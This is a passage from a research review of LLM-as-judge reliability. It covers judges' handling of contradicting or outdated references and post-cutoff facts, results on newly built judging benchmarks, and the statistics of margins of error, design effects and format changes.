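GPT-4o rejected 86% of the answers that matched the reference it was given, and most of those that matched its own knowledge instead. If it treated a real update the same way, it would mark up-to-date answers as wrong. Qwen-2.5-72B more often made the opposite mistake, accepting 77% of the answers that agreed with its own knowledge but contradicted the reference. In practice, this would mean giving credit for outdated answers.

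Errors of the first kind can spread when developers use a judge's verdicts to train another model. Yue (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied a judge that rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The model trained on the judge's verdicts refused to answer 98% of new questions of that type. When Yue blocked the reply "I don't know", the model got 94% right, so it had not forgotten the capitals. A judge that rejected every answer based on a recent reform might similarly teach a model to avoid the whole subject.

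### Why a firm belief does more harm than ignorance

FreshQA sorts its questions by whether the answer changes fast, slowly or never. The accuracy gap was small for fast-changing facts and large for facts that never change. Lee and colleagues suggest that judges are less confident about fast-changing facts and therefore more likely to accept the reference. If so, a judge with a reference answer should grade more accurately when it has no answer of its own than when it is confident in an outdated one.

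Other results support this explanation. The gap was larger when the swapped reference named a famous person, about whom a judge knows a lot, than when it named an obscure one. Disagreeing with the reference seems to do little harm to a judge's grading on its own. GPT-4o's own answer differed from FreshQA's original reference on 200 of the 452 questions, yet with those references it still graded 97% to 98% of answers correctly. It apparently had trouble only with references that it could confidently rule out. But the researchers did not measure the judges' confidence directly, and the wording of fast-changing questions may also signal that the answer could have changed.

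Facts that stay the same for years and then change, such as the number of Vietnam's provinces, may therefore be the most likely to mislead a judge. FreshQA's questions about slow-changing facts come closest to this case, but the swapped answers were made up rather than real updates.

The whole experiment is limited because every swapped reference was false by design, and a careful human grader might also object to one that names Dwayne Johnson as the Elephant Man. Real changes usually replace one believable answer with another, so the plausible swaps are a better guide. With these, 11 of the 13 judges lost 2 points or less on FreshQA, while GPT-4.1 lost 4.4 and GPT-4o lost 8.4. FreshQA is also not a true test of knowledge after the cutoff, since many of its answers never change or last changed before the judges' training data ended. The experiment measures how far judges follow a reference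 that contradicts their knowledge, and the results from random swaps probably overstate the problems that real changes would cause.

### Do stronger judges or better prompts help?

Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capacity does not remove the problem, and their results support this if capacity means size. On NaturalQuestions-Open with random swaps, the gap was 23.7 points for Qwen-2.5-7B and 30.4 for the much larger Qwen-2.5-32B. But GPT-5, the newest judge they tested, lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four collections with either random or plausible swaps. On SciQ with random swaps, training to reason reduced the gap from 49.3 points to 13.8 for Qwen-3-30B, but only from 44.3 to 40.0 for the smaller Qwen-3-4B.

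*Task Matters* (2025) also found that GPT-4o leaned towards its own knowledge when judging against a correct answer, but it suggests that the problem may be worse in stronger models. That is an inference from how GPT-5.2 handled conflicting information, whereas Lee and colleagues tested GPT-5 as a judge and found it much more reliable than GPT-4o.

The researchers tried four changes to the prompt, all with GPT-4o. The table shows the accuracy gap in points, so lower is better.

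| Prompt | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | FreshQA, random | FreshQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 32.8 | 8.4 |
| Instruction to use only the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 7.4 |
| Worked examples with swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 | 28.4 | 9.2 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 66.2 | 17.8 | 35.0 | 2.1 |
| Reasoning, with a vote over several attempts | 65.4 | 11.8 | 39.6 | 1.9 |

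Explicitly telling the judge to ignore outside knowledge helped in every case, but only modestly with plausible swaps. Reasoning helped a lot with plausible swaps and did harm with random ones, except on PopQA. Lee and colleagues read 50 verdicts that GPT-4o got right without reasoning but wrong with it, and in all of them it had overruled the reference. In one, the reference named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. GPT-4o's output acknowledged that the answer gave the same name, but marked it incorrect on the grounds that it should be Shere Khan.

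### Judging real events after the cutoff

*BLINDTOCHANGE* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) used real events instead of invented answers. It covered 2,078 deaths and 751 departures from office between February and June 2026. The latest training cutoff reported for any of the eight models tested was January 2026, although four of the eight providers reported none. The models had to answer requests for recommendations, such as which veteran British computer scientists could write a new foreword for an anthology. Suggesting Tony Hoare would be wrong because he died on 5 March 2026.

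The judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, received the changed fact with each request and response, and decided whether the response relied on the old fact. The researchers also asked the models directly about each event, and the judge graded those answers. To validate the judge, one researcher labelled 800 responses to both kinds of question without seeing its verdicts. The judge had accepted half of these responses, and its verdicts matched the researcher's labels on 794 of the 800. Most of the accepted recommendations in the sample still mentioned the person concerned, which made them harder to judge.

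This is good evidence that a judge can apply a new fact when the prompt states it and the question is narrow. The validation did not include a version without the update, so it doesn't show whether the judge could grade correctly without being given the fact. The judge may also have already known about some of the events, because the reported cutoffs are those of the tested models, and Google published the judge's model card in July 2026, after the last event.

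### When the reference is incomplete

References can also become outdated. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tests whether a judge notices that an answer cites a document that a later one has replaced. The researchers used 48 replacements among RFCs, the numbered documents that define internet standards. The judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, but no sentence saying that one had replaced the other. In some runs it also saw the cited document's entry in a record of replacements.

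When the record was correct, all four judges caught at least 47 of the 48 outdated citations, as a simple lookup would. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 replaced documents as still in force. The table shows how many of these 24 each judge caught.

| Judge | Documents only | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled unverified | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
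|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record, and the judges raised no objection in nearly all the cases they missed. A second random set of deletions gave similar results. When Shah and colleagues let the judges report a conflict between the record and the documents, Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 citations, but none of the others did so for more than three.

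When warned that the record was incomplete, every judge except Gemma again caught most of the wrong answers it had missed with the record, but false alarms also returned. Forty-eight of the test answers cited documents that a later one had updated but not replaced. GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to eight of these when it had only the documents, to none with the record, and to eight with the record and the warning. The judges seem to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the documents, without weighing one against the other.

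Shah and colleagues' judges followed a misleading record, while many of Lee and colleagues' judges overruled a false reference. Both results would make sense if judges accept information in the prompt unless they are highly confident it is wrong, but neither study tested that explanation. The RFC study is small, with 36 different deleted replacements across the two draws, and most replacements had nearly the same title as the document they replaced. Where the title had changed, Gemma caught only 2 of 15 even without a record, and an amended contract may look even less like the original.

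### What a date in the prompt can fix

A date can help a judge that knows both the old and the new fact. When Phan and Nguyen added a post-reform date to their questions, some models that had usually given the old province switched to the new one every time. The position of the date matters. In a follow-up with 80 addresses, they put the current date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. With reasoning off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in at least 68% of their answers. With an "as of" phrase in the question itself and reasoning on, seven of eight models never gave only the old province.

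Stating a date also settles which answer counts as correct. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) introduces a Japanese test set in which every claim has a reference time, because the answers to 46% of its questions can change. Giving the models the reference time changed the scores of some but not others.

*Dating the Model* (2026) reports that some providers and default prompt templates silently add the current date, so two runs of the same test on different days may not use the same prompt. An implausible date can also lower scores. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) describes a Llama model whose template states a cutoff of December 2023. The model's score on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, fell by 18.8 points when the prompt gave the year as 1941, but not when the researchers also changed the stated cutoff to 1900. Testers should therefore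 set the date themselves and record it, although this won't give the judge facts it never learned.

### What search can fix

A judge with a search tool could look up new facts if it realises it needs to. Phukan and colleagues found that most models could do so when asked directly, for example, whether a person was still alive, but were much less accurate when they had to make recommendations. With the providers' own search tools and high reasoning effort, the median drop was 27.5 points for deaths and 15 points for departures from office. The researchers suggest that models are more inclined to check whether someone still holds a position because officeholders change routinely. As with FreshQA, the models had more trouble when they had less reason to expect a change.

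Most of the failures involving deaths occurred because the model never searched for the relevant fact. In tests with a common search tool, Claude Opus 4.7 did not search for 23% of the requests involving deaths, even at high effort. These models were writing answers, and a judge told to look for errors might check more often. But a judge reading a list of suggested speakers faces much the same difficulty, because nothing in the list indicates that one of them may have died. If the judge's prompt named the facts to check, the task would become the kind of direct question that models handle well.

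Search can still fail. Niwa and colleagues found that models verified claims less accurately when they had to find the relevant passage in longer or multiple sources. In one of Phukan and colleagues' examples, GLM-5.1 found a news report of the American football player Craig Morton's death and recommended Morton anyway. In another, DeepSeek-V4-Pro checked whether the hot-rod builder Ed Iskenderian, who had died in February 2026, was still alive. Although its prompt gave the current date, the model searched for "alive 2025" and found only reports of his birthday celebrations.

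## How have judges scored on newly written test material?

Since 2025, several research groups have built new test sets for judges instead of relying on public ones. The tests range from everyday requests to Olympiad proofs and plans for scientific research. Scores vary widely, with the best judge reaching 84% on one test and 60% on another. The tests also differ in which parts of an item were new, so a low score can have several explanations.

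### New queries from real users

For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues assembled 1,865 items in six domains. Most of the prompts are previously unreleased user queries from WildChat, a project that collects people's chatbot conversations with their consent. The responses come from 20 language models and, in some cases, people.

| Domain | Items | Source of prompts | What decides the right response |
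|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Unreleased queries | Two language models must agree on whether it is accurate |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Unreleased queries with an added constraint | A program checks the constraint |
| Mathematics | 183 | Unreleased queries | A majority vote, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | CoCoNot, an existing collection | Rubrics, then a manual check |
| Focus | 495 | Unreleased queries | The wrong responses answer a slightly altered query |
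| Ties | 102 | The researchers | A manual check |

The four domains with unreleased queries contain 1,313 items, or 70% of the test. The safety prompts are older, so some judges may have been trained on them. In the Ties domain, a question such as "Name a color of the rainbow" has several right answers. A judge must rank every right answer above every wrong one, and it scores higher if it gives the right ones similar ratings.

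The table shows the overall scores of six judges, in percent. Each is the unweighted average of the judge's scores in the six domains. The last two judges are versions of the 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, from before and after its developers removed training prompts that overlapped with the first RewardBench.

| Judge | Overall | Focus | Safety | Ties | Factuality | Mathematics | Precise instructions |
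|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 98.4 | 96.7 | 81.2 | 84.6 | 77.6 | 66.3 |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | 82.1 | 96.8 | 91.3 | 90.1 | 87.2 | 72.7 | 54.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (prompted) | 79.5 | 80.5 | 88.1 | 81.1 | 75.5 | 89.8 | 61.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 (prompted) | 76.5 | 86.2 | 89.5 | 83.7 | 82.7 | 74.9 | 41.9 |
| Skywork 27B, original | 75.8 | 93.2 | 94.2 | 82.6 | 73.7 | 70.5 | 40.3 |
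| Skywork 27B, cleaned data | 75.3 | 91.7 | 96.9 | 81.8 | 76.7 | 67.2 | 37.5 |

The top figure, 84.1%, is the best score that Malik and colleagues report. They prompted each general-purpose model in two ways and kept the better result, which slightly inflates the prompted judges' scores.

Models scored about 20 points lower on average on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench. Part of this drop comes from the format, since a judge must pick the best of four responses instead of the better of two. Contamination seems to explain little of it. The original Skywork model fell from 93.8% to 75.8%, and the version trained on cleaned data fell from 94.3% to 75.3%. If training prompts that overlapped with the first test had inflated the original model's score there, it should have lost more than the other version, but it lost a point less.

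The domain scores also suggest that new prompts were not the main difficulty. The original Skywork model scored 91.4% on the Chat Hard category of the first RewardBench and 93.2% on its successor, Focus, even though Focus has new prompts and four responses to choose from. However, the wrong responses in Focus may be easier to spot.

The lowest scores are for precise instructions, such as avoiding a particular letter, which the first RewardBench did not test. Without this domain, the cleaned Skywork model would average 82.9%. The domain uses a different standard of judgement from the earlier benchmark, and training on general preferences does little to teach a reward model that standard.

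Both versions include mathematics. In the first version, boxed answers marked the correct responses. The new items use responses that models wrote without special instructions, so that cue is probably gone. Some of the drop in mathematics scores may therefore reflect a fairer test.

### Proofs from recent competitions

Mathematics competitions are a convenient source of fresh material because they produce new problems every year. *MathArena* (2025) tested models on these problems soon after each competition. For problems with a final answer, a program compared the model's answer with the correct one, and an LLM judge checked whether the two were equivalent. For proofs, the researchers considered automated grading insufficient and relied on human experts.

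Two other studies from 2025 were more encouraging. One of them, *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025), had models grade 90 solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro, as well as MathArena's collection of solutions to the 2025 International and USA Mathematical Olympiads (IMO and USAMO). The models reliably recognised flawed solutions, even subtly flawed ones, but were worse at assigning partial credit. Grading in several steps brought their marks closer to the human ones.

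*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports results for ProofAutoGrader, which marked 840 solutions by 14 models. Its average grades for each model had a correlation with expert grades of 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. Averaging hides errors on individual solutions. Random errors of typically 2 marks per solution, for example, would shrink to about 0.4 marks in an average over 30 solutions. A grader can therefore rank models well and still mark many solutions wrongly, so the researchers recommend human checks where individual grades matter.

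The newest comparison, *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* by Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), looks at individual solutions. They took correct solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems and inserted errors that should lower the mark by a chosen amount. Two experts graded the 48 resulting flawed solutions from 0 to 7.

They measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Let O(i, j) be the number of solutions that receive mark i from one grader and mark j from the other. Let E(i, j) be the number expected if the graders gave their marks independently. Then

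weighted kappa = 1 − [sum of w(i, j) · O(i, j)] / [sum of w(i, j) · E(i, j)], where w(i, j) = (i − j)² / 49.

The two experts had a weighted kappa of 0.76, where a disagreement of 7 marks counts 49 times as much as a disagreement of 1 mark. They gave the same mark to 58% of the solutions and were within one mark of each other on 85%.

Even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, none of the 14 models in the main comparison reached 0.70, a level that some researchers treat as acceptable for automated scoring in education. Without these aids, the best model reached only 0.53. The table gives more detail for four models that had both aids. Its last two columns show how many marks too many (+) or too few (−) each model gave on average.

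| Grader | Kappa, one attempt | Kappa, majority of 16 | Kappa, MABGrader | Average error, majority of 16 | Average error, MABGrader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.66 | −0.62 | −0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.63 | +1.38 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.57 | +1.81 | −0.98 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.35 | +2.15 | +0.20 |

With ordinary prompting, three of the four judges were too generous, by 1.4 to 2.2 marks out of 7. This may be partly due to how the solutions were made, because most of the text in a sabotaged correct proof is still correct.

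In MABGrader, the researchers' own method, the model writes a justification for every mark from 0 to 7 and then repeatedly rates how fair these justifications are, with most ratings going to the marks that look most promising. This helped three of the models a lot, which suggests that they had detected more of the errors than their first marks reflected.

The aids did not help every grader. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B agreed more closely with the experts when they graded without the aids. Ospanov and colleagues found that smaller models like these often failed to follow the reference solution and made up content instead.

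The graders' kappa was on average 0.07 higher on solutions where Claude Opus 4.6 had inserted the errors than on solutions to the same six problems with human-made errors. Because the problems were the same, the difference comes from the responses or their trusted grades.

Ospanov and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on such machine-made examples. With both aids, Qwen3.5-9B's kappa rose from 0.02 to 0.35, and Qwen3.5-27B's from 0.36 to 0.47. But the training examples covered the same competition problems as the test, so these gains don't show how the models would grade proofs of new problems.

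The USAMO problems were not new to many graders either. The competition took place in March 2025, and MathArena later published solutions and marking schemes. The training data of a 2026 model may have included the problems, solutions and marking schemes, though not the flawed solutions. The study therefore mainly tests judges on new responses. The study is also small, and the four models in the table are behind the strongest models of late 2026, which may grade better.

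### New research proposals with private labels

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well LLM judges predict which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. Unlike Olympiad proofs, which have a marking scheme, these proposals have no agreed standard for judging them.

Baig and colleagues built a test in which the questions, proposals and labels were all new. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals to answer 45 questions. One question was what research could help to anticipate attacks on a safety system that nobody has yet designed tests for. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was confident and saw a clear difference in quality. Baig and colleagues share the labels only with AI safety researchers who ask for them.

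Scores from other researchers, used to estimate human accuracy, agreed with these labels on 77% of pairs. Agreement was 83% on the pairs where a second researcher had scored both proposals, but there were only 50 of these.

The 19 models scored between about 41% and 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest and was the only model above the range that chance could explain, though only narrowly. However, if 19 guessers independently took a test of 92 pairs, the highest score would average about 60%.

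Fable 5's improvement with extra reasoning is better evidence of skill. Its accuracy rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning effort to 60% at the highest. When it had to score each proposal separately, which is harder, its accuracy rose from 46% to 58%. None of the other four models in this comparison improved in both settings.

Baig and colleagues identified two reasons for the low scores, one of which was the order in which the two proposals were presented. Swapping them changed the probability a model gave that one was better by up to 25 percentage points. Models with larger changes tended to be less accurate, even though the researchers had averaged each model's answers over both orders.

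The other was the motivating question, which the judge could see next to the proposals. The rubric told judges not to focus on how well a proposal answered it. But when both proposals came from the same question, the models' explanations suggest that how well they answered it drove 42% of predictions, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Removing the question from the judge's prompt raised accuracy on same-question pairs by 17 points.

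There were only 18 such pairs, so this gain amounts to about three pairs. Even so, the 18 pairs noticeably affected the total. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs with different questions, but on only 60% of all pairs. If both figures come from the same runs, it got only about 4 of the other 18 pairs right. As with LLMBar, a judge that follows a misleading cue can do worse than chance.

Showing the models some of the researchers' other preferences helped GPT-5.6 Sol but not Opus 5. Models given these examples often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher seemed to like, much as fine-tuned judges learn shortcuts from their training examples.

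A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, while Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers' preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, which supports part of the objection. A more careful judge might sometimes be correct to disagree with the label.

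Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though Baig and colleagues describe both as leading models on general tests of AI agents. Each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so small differences between models mean little.

There is no set of comparable older proposals, labelled by similar researchers, on which to test the same judges. These results therefore don't show that the judges did badly because the proposals were new. The judges might do just as badly on research proposals from 2020.

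### Proposals that judges may have seen

In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) used older proposals to test judges on a related task, telling whether a planned experiment would properly test its hypothesis. They started from 35,209 papers submitted between 2022 and 2026 to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and kept those whose reviewers largely agreed about soundness. Gemini 2.5 Pro then extracted each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan in nearly the original wording, leaving out the results. The final set has 641 proposals that reviewers rated sound and 458 they rated unsound.

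ICLR publishes its submissions and reviews, so both the proposals and the verdicts could be in a judge's training data. The twelve prompted judges still did poorly. The table shows averages for all twelve and results for three of them, in percent. The strict prompt told judges to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong.

| Judge | Unsound rejected, standard prompt | Sound accepted, standard prompt | Unsound rejected, strict prompt | Sound accepted, strict prompt |
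|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of twelve | 26.0 | 91.8 | 80.1 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.6 | 74.6 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.2 | 97.2 | 72.2 | 66.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.0 | 96.1 | 89.1 | 35.9 |

With the standard prompt, the judges accepted 74% of the unsound proposals. The strict prompt cut this to 20%, but the judges then rejected most of the sound proposals too. With sound and unsound proposals weighted equally, average accuracy was 58.9% under the standard prompt and 58.2% under the strict one. For most judges, the strict prompt mainly made rejection more likely, whether or not the proposal was sound. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, with accuracy rising from 62.7% to 69.3%.

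The judges probably recalled few of the reviewers' verdicts, because recalling them would have led the judges to reject more of the unsound proposals. Having seen a paper in training could also have made a judge more likely to approve it, but Ho and colleagues found the same leniency on a subset with a lower risk of contamination.

A more serious objection is that the labels came from conference reviewers who had read the full papers, including results, and may have marked some down for flaws that are not visible in the proposals. To check this, twelve machine-learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals using only the text given to the models. The models still accepted 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers considered unsound.

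Judges thus do poorly at assessing research proposals even when the material is not new. The low scores on TASTE are therefore less likely to be due to its proposals being new, although judging soundness is a different task from judging overall quality.

### Training on older papers and testing on newer ones

The best evidence that a judge can stay accurate on later material also comes from judging research papers. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained judges to predict which of two papers had more citations, using only the titles, abstracts and publication dates. The training data had 720,341 pairs of papers published up to 2024, matched by field and period so that a judge could not simply choose the older paper or the one from the busier field. The judges reasoned in writing before each prediction, and reinforcement learning rewarded correct predictions.

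The researchers called the result Scientific Judge and trained eight versions from different base models. They tested the versions on 1,000 pairs of papers from the same period as the training data and 904 pairs from 2025. The table shows consistent accuracy in percent.

| Base model | Up to 2024, before training | Up to 2024, after training | 2025, before training | 2025, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
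| Qwen3-30B | 69.7 | 82.7 | 71.7 | 83.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.1 | 77.3 | 64.7 | 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 63.5 | 81.5 | 59.3 | 73.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58.2 | 79.9 | 56.1 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.2 | 76.6 | 47.1 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.0 | 72.8 | 25.1 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.3 | 61.9 | 23.3 | 66.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.3 | 57.9 | 45.5 | 58.7 |

Training raised accuracy by an average of 26.4 points on papers from the training period and 22.2 points on papers from 2025, so about 84% of the gain carried over. Some of the gain does not reflect better judgement of research. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right in both orders on only 5.3% of the older pairs, far below the 25% expected from random guessing, so its choices must have depended heavily on the order in which the papers appeared. Much of its improvement probably came from relying less on that order. The larger models started well above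 25%, so more of their gain is likely to be real skill at predicting citations.

The best version matched or beat much larger prompted judges. On the older pairs, Qwen3-30B scored 82.7% after training, GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 68.7%. Memorisation may have raised the prompted judges' scores somewhat, since a model trained on much of the scientific literature could have learned which of two older papers became famous.

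The same issue complicates the 2025 results. The four Qwen2.5 judges with 3 to 32 billion parameters scored about 7 or 8 points lower on the 2025 papers than on the older ones, while the two Qwen3 judges scored slightly higher. Qwen2.5 came out in September 2024, so its pretraining data cannot contain papers from 2025, but the later Qwen3's might. However, the Llama judge, whose base model is older than Qwen2.5, did not lose accuracy, and neither did the smallest Qwen2.5 judge. Less than half of the drop for the four Qwen2.5 judges existed before training, which suggests that some of what they learned about citations applied only to the earlier period.

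Tong and colleagues also report that the learned judgement carries over to fields missing from the training data and to other measures of how researchers receive a paper, and that the gains persist in controlled comparisons. All these tests measure popularity with other researchers, which is only loosely related to quality. In one example, a trained judge correctly favoured a paper on an optimisation algorithm over one on synthetic training data, giving the reason that optimisation methods stay relevant for longer. A rule like this can work for years and then fail when the field's interests change, and testing on one later year leaves little time for such a change to appear.

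### What was new in each test

The table shows which parts of each of the five tests were new when the researchers ran it. A research proposal or paper counts as the text to be judged.

| Test | Questions | Text to be judged | Trusted verdicts | Facts needed for the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 (Malik and colleagues) | 70% unreleased | New responses | New | Mostly old |
| Olympiad proofs (Ospanov and colleagues) | Public since March 2025 | New flawed solutions | New | Old, since the mathematics does not change |
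| TASTE (Baig and colleagues) | New | New proposals | New and private | Perhaps some recent research |
| SoundnessBench (Ho and colleagues) | One standard question | Extracts from public papers | Public review scores, plus 327 new expert labels | Mostly old |
| Scientific Judge, 2025 papers (Tong and colleagues) | One standard question | New papers, though some base models may have seen them | New citation counts | Partly new, such as which topics became popular |

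The amount of new material does not predict the scores. RewardBench 2 and TASTE both combined largely new questions with new responses and new verdicts, yet the best judge scored 84% on RewardBench 2 and 60% on TASTE, even though random guessing would score lower on RewardBench 2. SoundnessBench had the most familiar material and some of the weakest results. The best version of Scientific Judge was as accurate on 2025 papers as on older ones.

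Scores seem to depend more on what judges can base their verdicts on. In several domains of RewardBench 2, a judge can check a response against the question, a calculation or an explicit constraint. Scientific Judge trained on hundreds of thousands of examples with the same kind of label as its test. The judges in TASTE had neither advantage, and even experienced researchers disagreed with about a quarter of the labels. This comparison is only suggestive, because the tests also differed in subject, format and judges.

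None of the five tests was designed to measure the effect of new facts, so a strong result on any of them is little evidence that a judge will recognise a correct answer that depends on a recent event.

A judge with a training cutoff in late 2026 could have been trained on the RewardBench 2 prompts, the official USAMO solutions, and the 2025 papers along with discussion of which ones succeeded. It probably would not have been trained on the TASTE labels if the researchers who receive them keep them private.

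## How can one tell whether novelty caused a drop in accuracy?

Suppose a judge scores 80% on an established test set and 70% on a new one. The judge may have memorised items from the established set, but five other explanations would also fit these scores.

| Explanation | What changed | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Lost memorisation | The judge had learned answers or verdicts from the old set | Reword the old items, or compare judges with different training cutoffs |
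| Different kind of material | The subject, style or useful cues | Write new items of the old kind, and run baselines that see only part of the input |
| Harder items | The new items would lower any judge's score | Run a second judge that could have seen both sets |
| Noisier labels | More of the trusted verdicts are wrong | Have the same people relabel a sample of both sets |
| Changed format | The number of responses, the prompt or the scoring rule | Score both sets in the same format |
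| Chance | Nothing | Calculate the margin of error |

Several of these can be true at once, so the tests have to divide the drop between them.

### Could the drop be chance?

A verdict counts as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If a judge is right with probability p, the variance of one verdict is p(1 − p), and the variance of the average over n independent items is p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this is the standard error, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing next to every score. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. For a judge at chance on 92 pairs, the number in *TASTE*, the margin is

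1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) = 0.102, or about 10 points.

This interval is slightly too narrow for small test sets. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations in which nominal 95% intervals for tests of 100 items contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails for a judge that gets 20 out of 20 right, because it gives a margin of error of zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval instead. For 20 out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

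A comparison between two test sets has sampling error on both sides. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each set needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Detecting a fall from 75% to 70% takes 7.84 × (0.1875 + 0.21) / 0.0025, or about 1,250 items per set. Detecting a fall from 75% to 65% takes only about 330. With 92 pairs in each set, a tester could reliably detect only a fall of about 19 points or more. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that does this kind of calculation.

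These figures assume that the items are independent, which they are not if the same text appears in several of them. If a judge overrates one response, it may get every pair containing that response wrong. Let m be the number of items that share a source, and let ρ be the correlation between the judge's results on two such items. The variance then grows by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

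design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ, and effective sample = n / design effect.

If 100 pairs come in groups of 10 and the correlation between results in the same group (ρ) is 0.2, the design effect is 2.8. The 100 pairs then give about as much information as 36 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 10 points to 16. *TASTE* draws its 92 pairs from only 50 proposals and allows each proposal to appear in up to ten pairs, so its true margin is probably wider than 10 points. Showing each pair in both orders does not double the sample size.

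The size of the effect depends on how alike the related items are. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured it on GSM-Symbolic, which contains many versions of each school mathematics problem. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 different templates and 9.2 points when they came from only 10. Programming tasks from the same software project were much less alike, with a typical correlation (ρ) of only 0.03. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave a score only as precise as about 26 tasks chosen at random would. Testers can allow for this with clustered standard errors, which Miller found to be up to three times the ordinary ones. However, Qiu shows that a similar correction, which resamples whole sources, is unreliable when a test has very few sources. Estimating ρ from earlier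 results works better.

### Did the format change?

To pick the best of four responses, as in most of *RewardBench 2*, a judge has to prefer the correct response to each of three wrong ones. If it is right on 90% of pairs and its errors are independent, it will pick the best of four on

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729,

or about 73% of items. Its score falls by 17 points with no loss of skill. Correcting for the lower chance level does not remove the difference. On a scale where guessing is 0 and perfection is 1, the judge still falls from 0.80 to 0.64.

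Accuracy falls less than it would if errors were independent, which they rarely are. A correct response with clumsy wording may lose to all three wrong ones, so three errors on pairs become one error on a set of four. If all the errors coincided in this way, the judge would still score 90%. A reward model's errors must be somewhat correlated, because it uses the same score for the correct response in all three comparisons. If the errors come from normally distributed noise of equal size in each response's score, 90% accuracy on pairs becomes about 78% on sets of four.

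Scores fell by about 20 points when Malik and colleagues moved from pairs to four responses per item in *RewardBench 2*. A reward model with 94% accuracy on pairs would get about 83% of the new items right if its errors were independent. The change in format could therefore explain about 11 points of the drop, and fewer if the errors were correlated. A tester can check this directly by splitting each item into three pairs, each with the correct response and one wrong one, and comparing the judge's accuracy on these with its accuracy on the old pairs.

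The scoring rule can matter just as much. Xu and Gao examined a test called Aegis, in which a judge names all the AI agents that made mistakes in a conversation. GPT-4.1 scored 50.0% on a measure that gives partial credit, but the same verdicts scored only 20.7% when its list had to be exactly right. A baseline that blamed every agent scored 49.2% with partial credit and 1.5% without it.

### Are the new labels less reliable?

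If some of the trusted verdicts are wrong, even a perfect judge will appear to make mistakes. Let r be the share of pairs on which the trusted verdict is right, and a the share on which the judge is right. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = a · r + (1 − a)(1 − r).

A judge with a true accuracy of 85% scores 81.5% if 95% of the labels are right, and 71% if only 80% are. The second test set makes it look 10.5 points worse. A tester who knows r can recover the true figure:

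a = (measured accuracy + r − 1) / (2r − 1).

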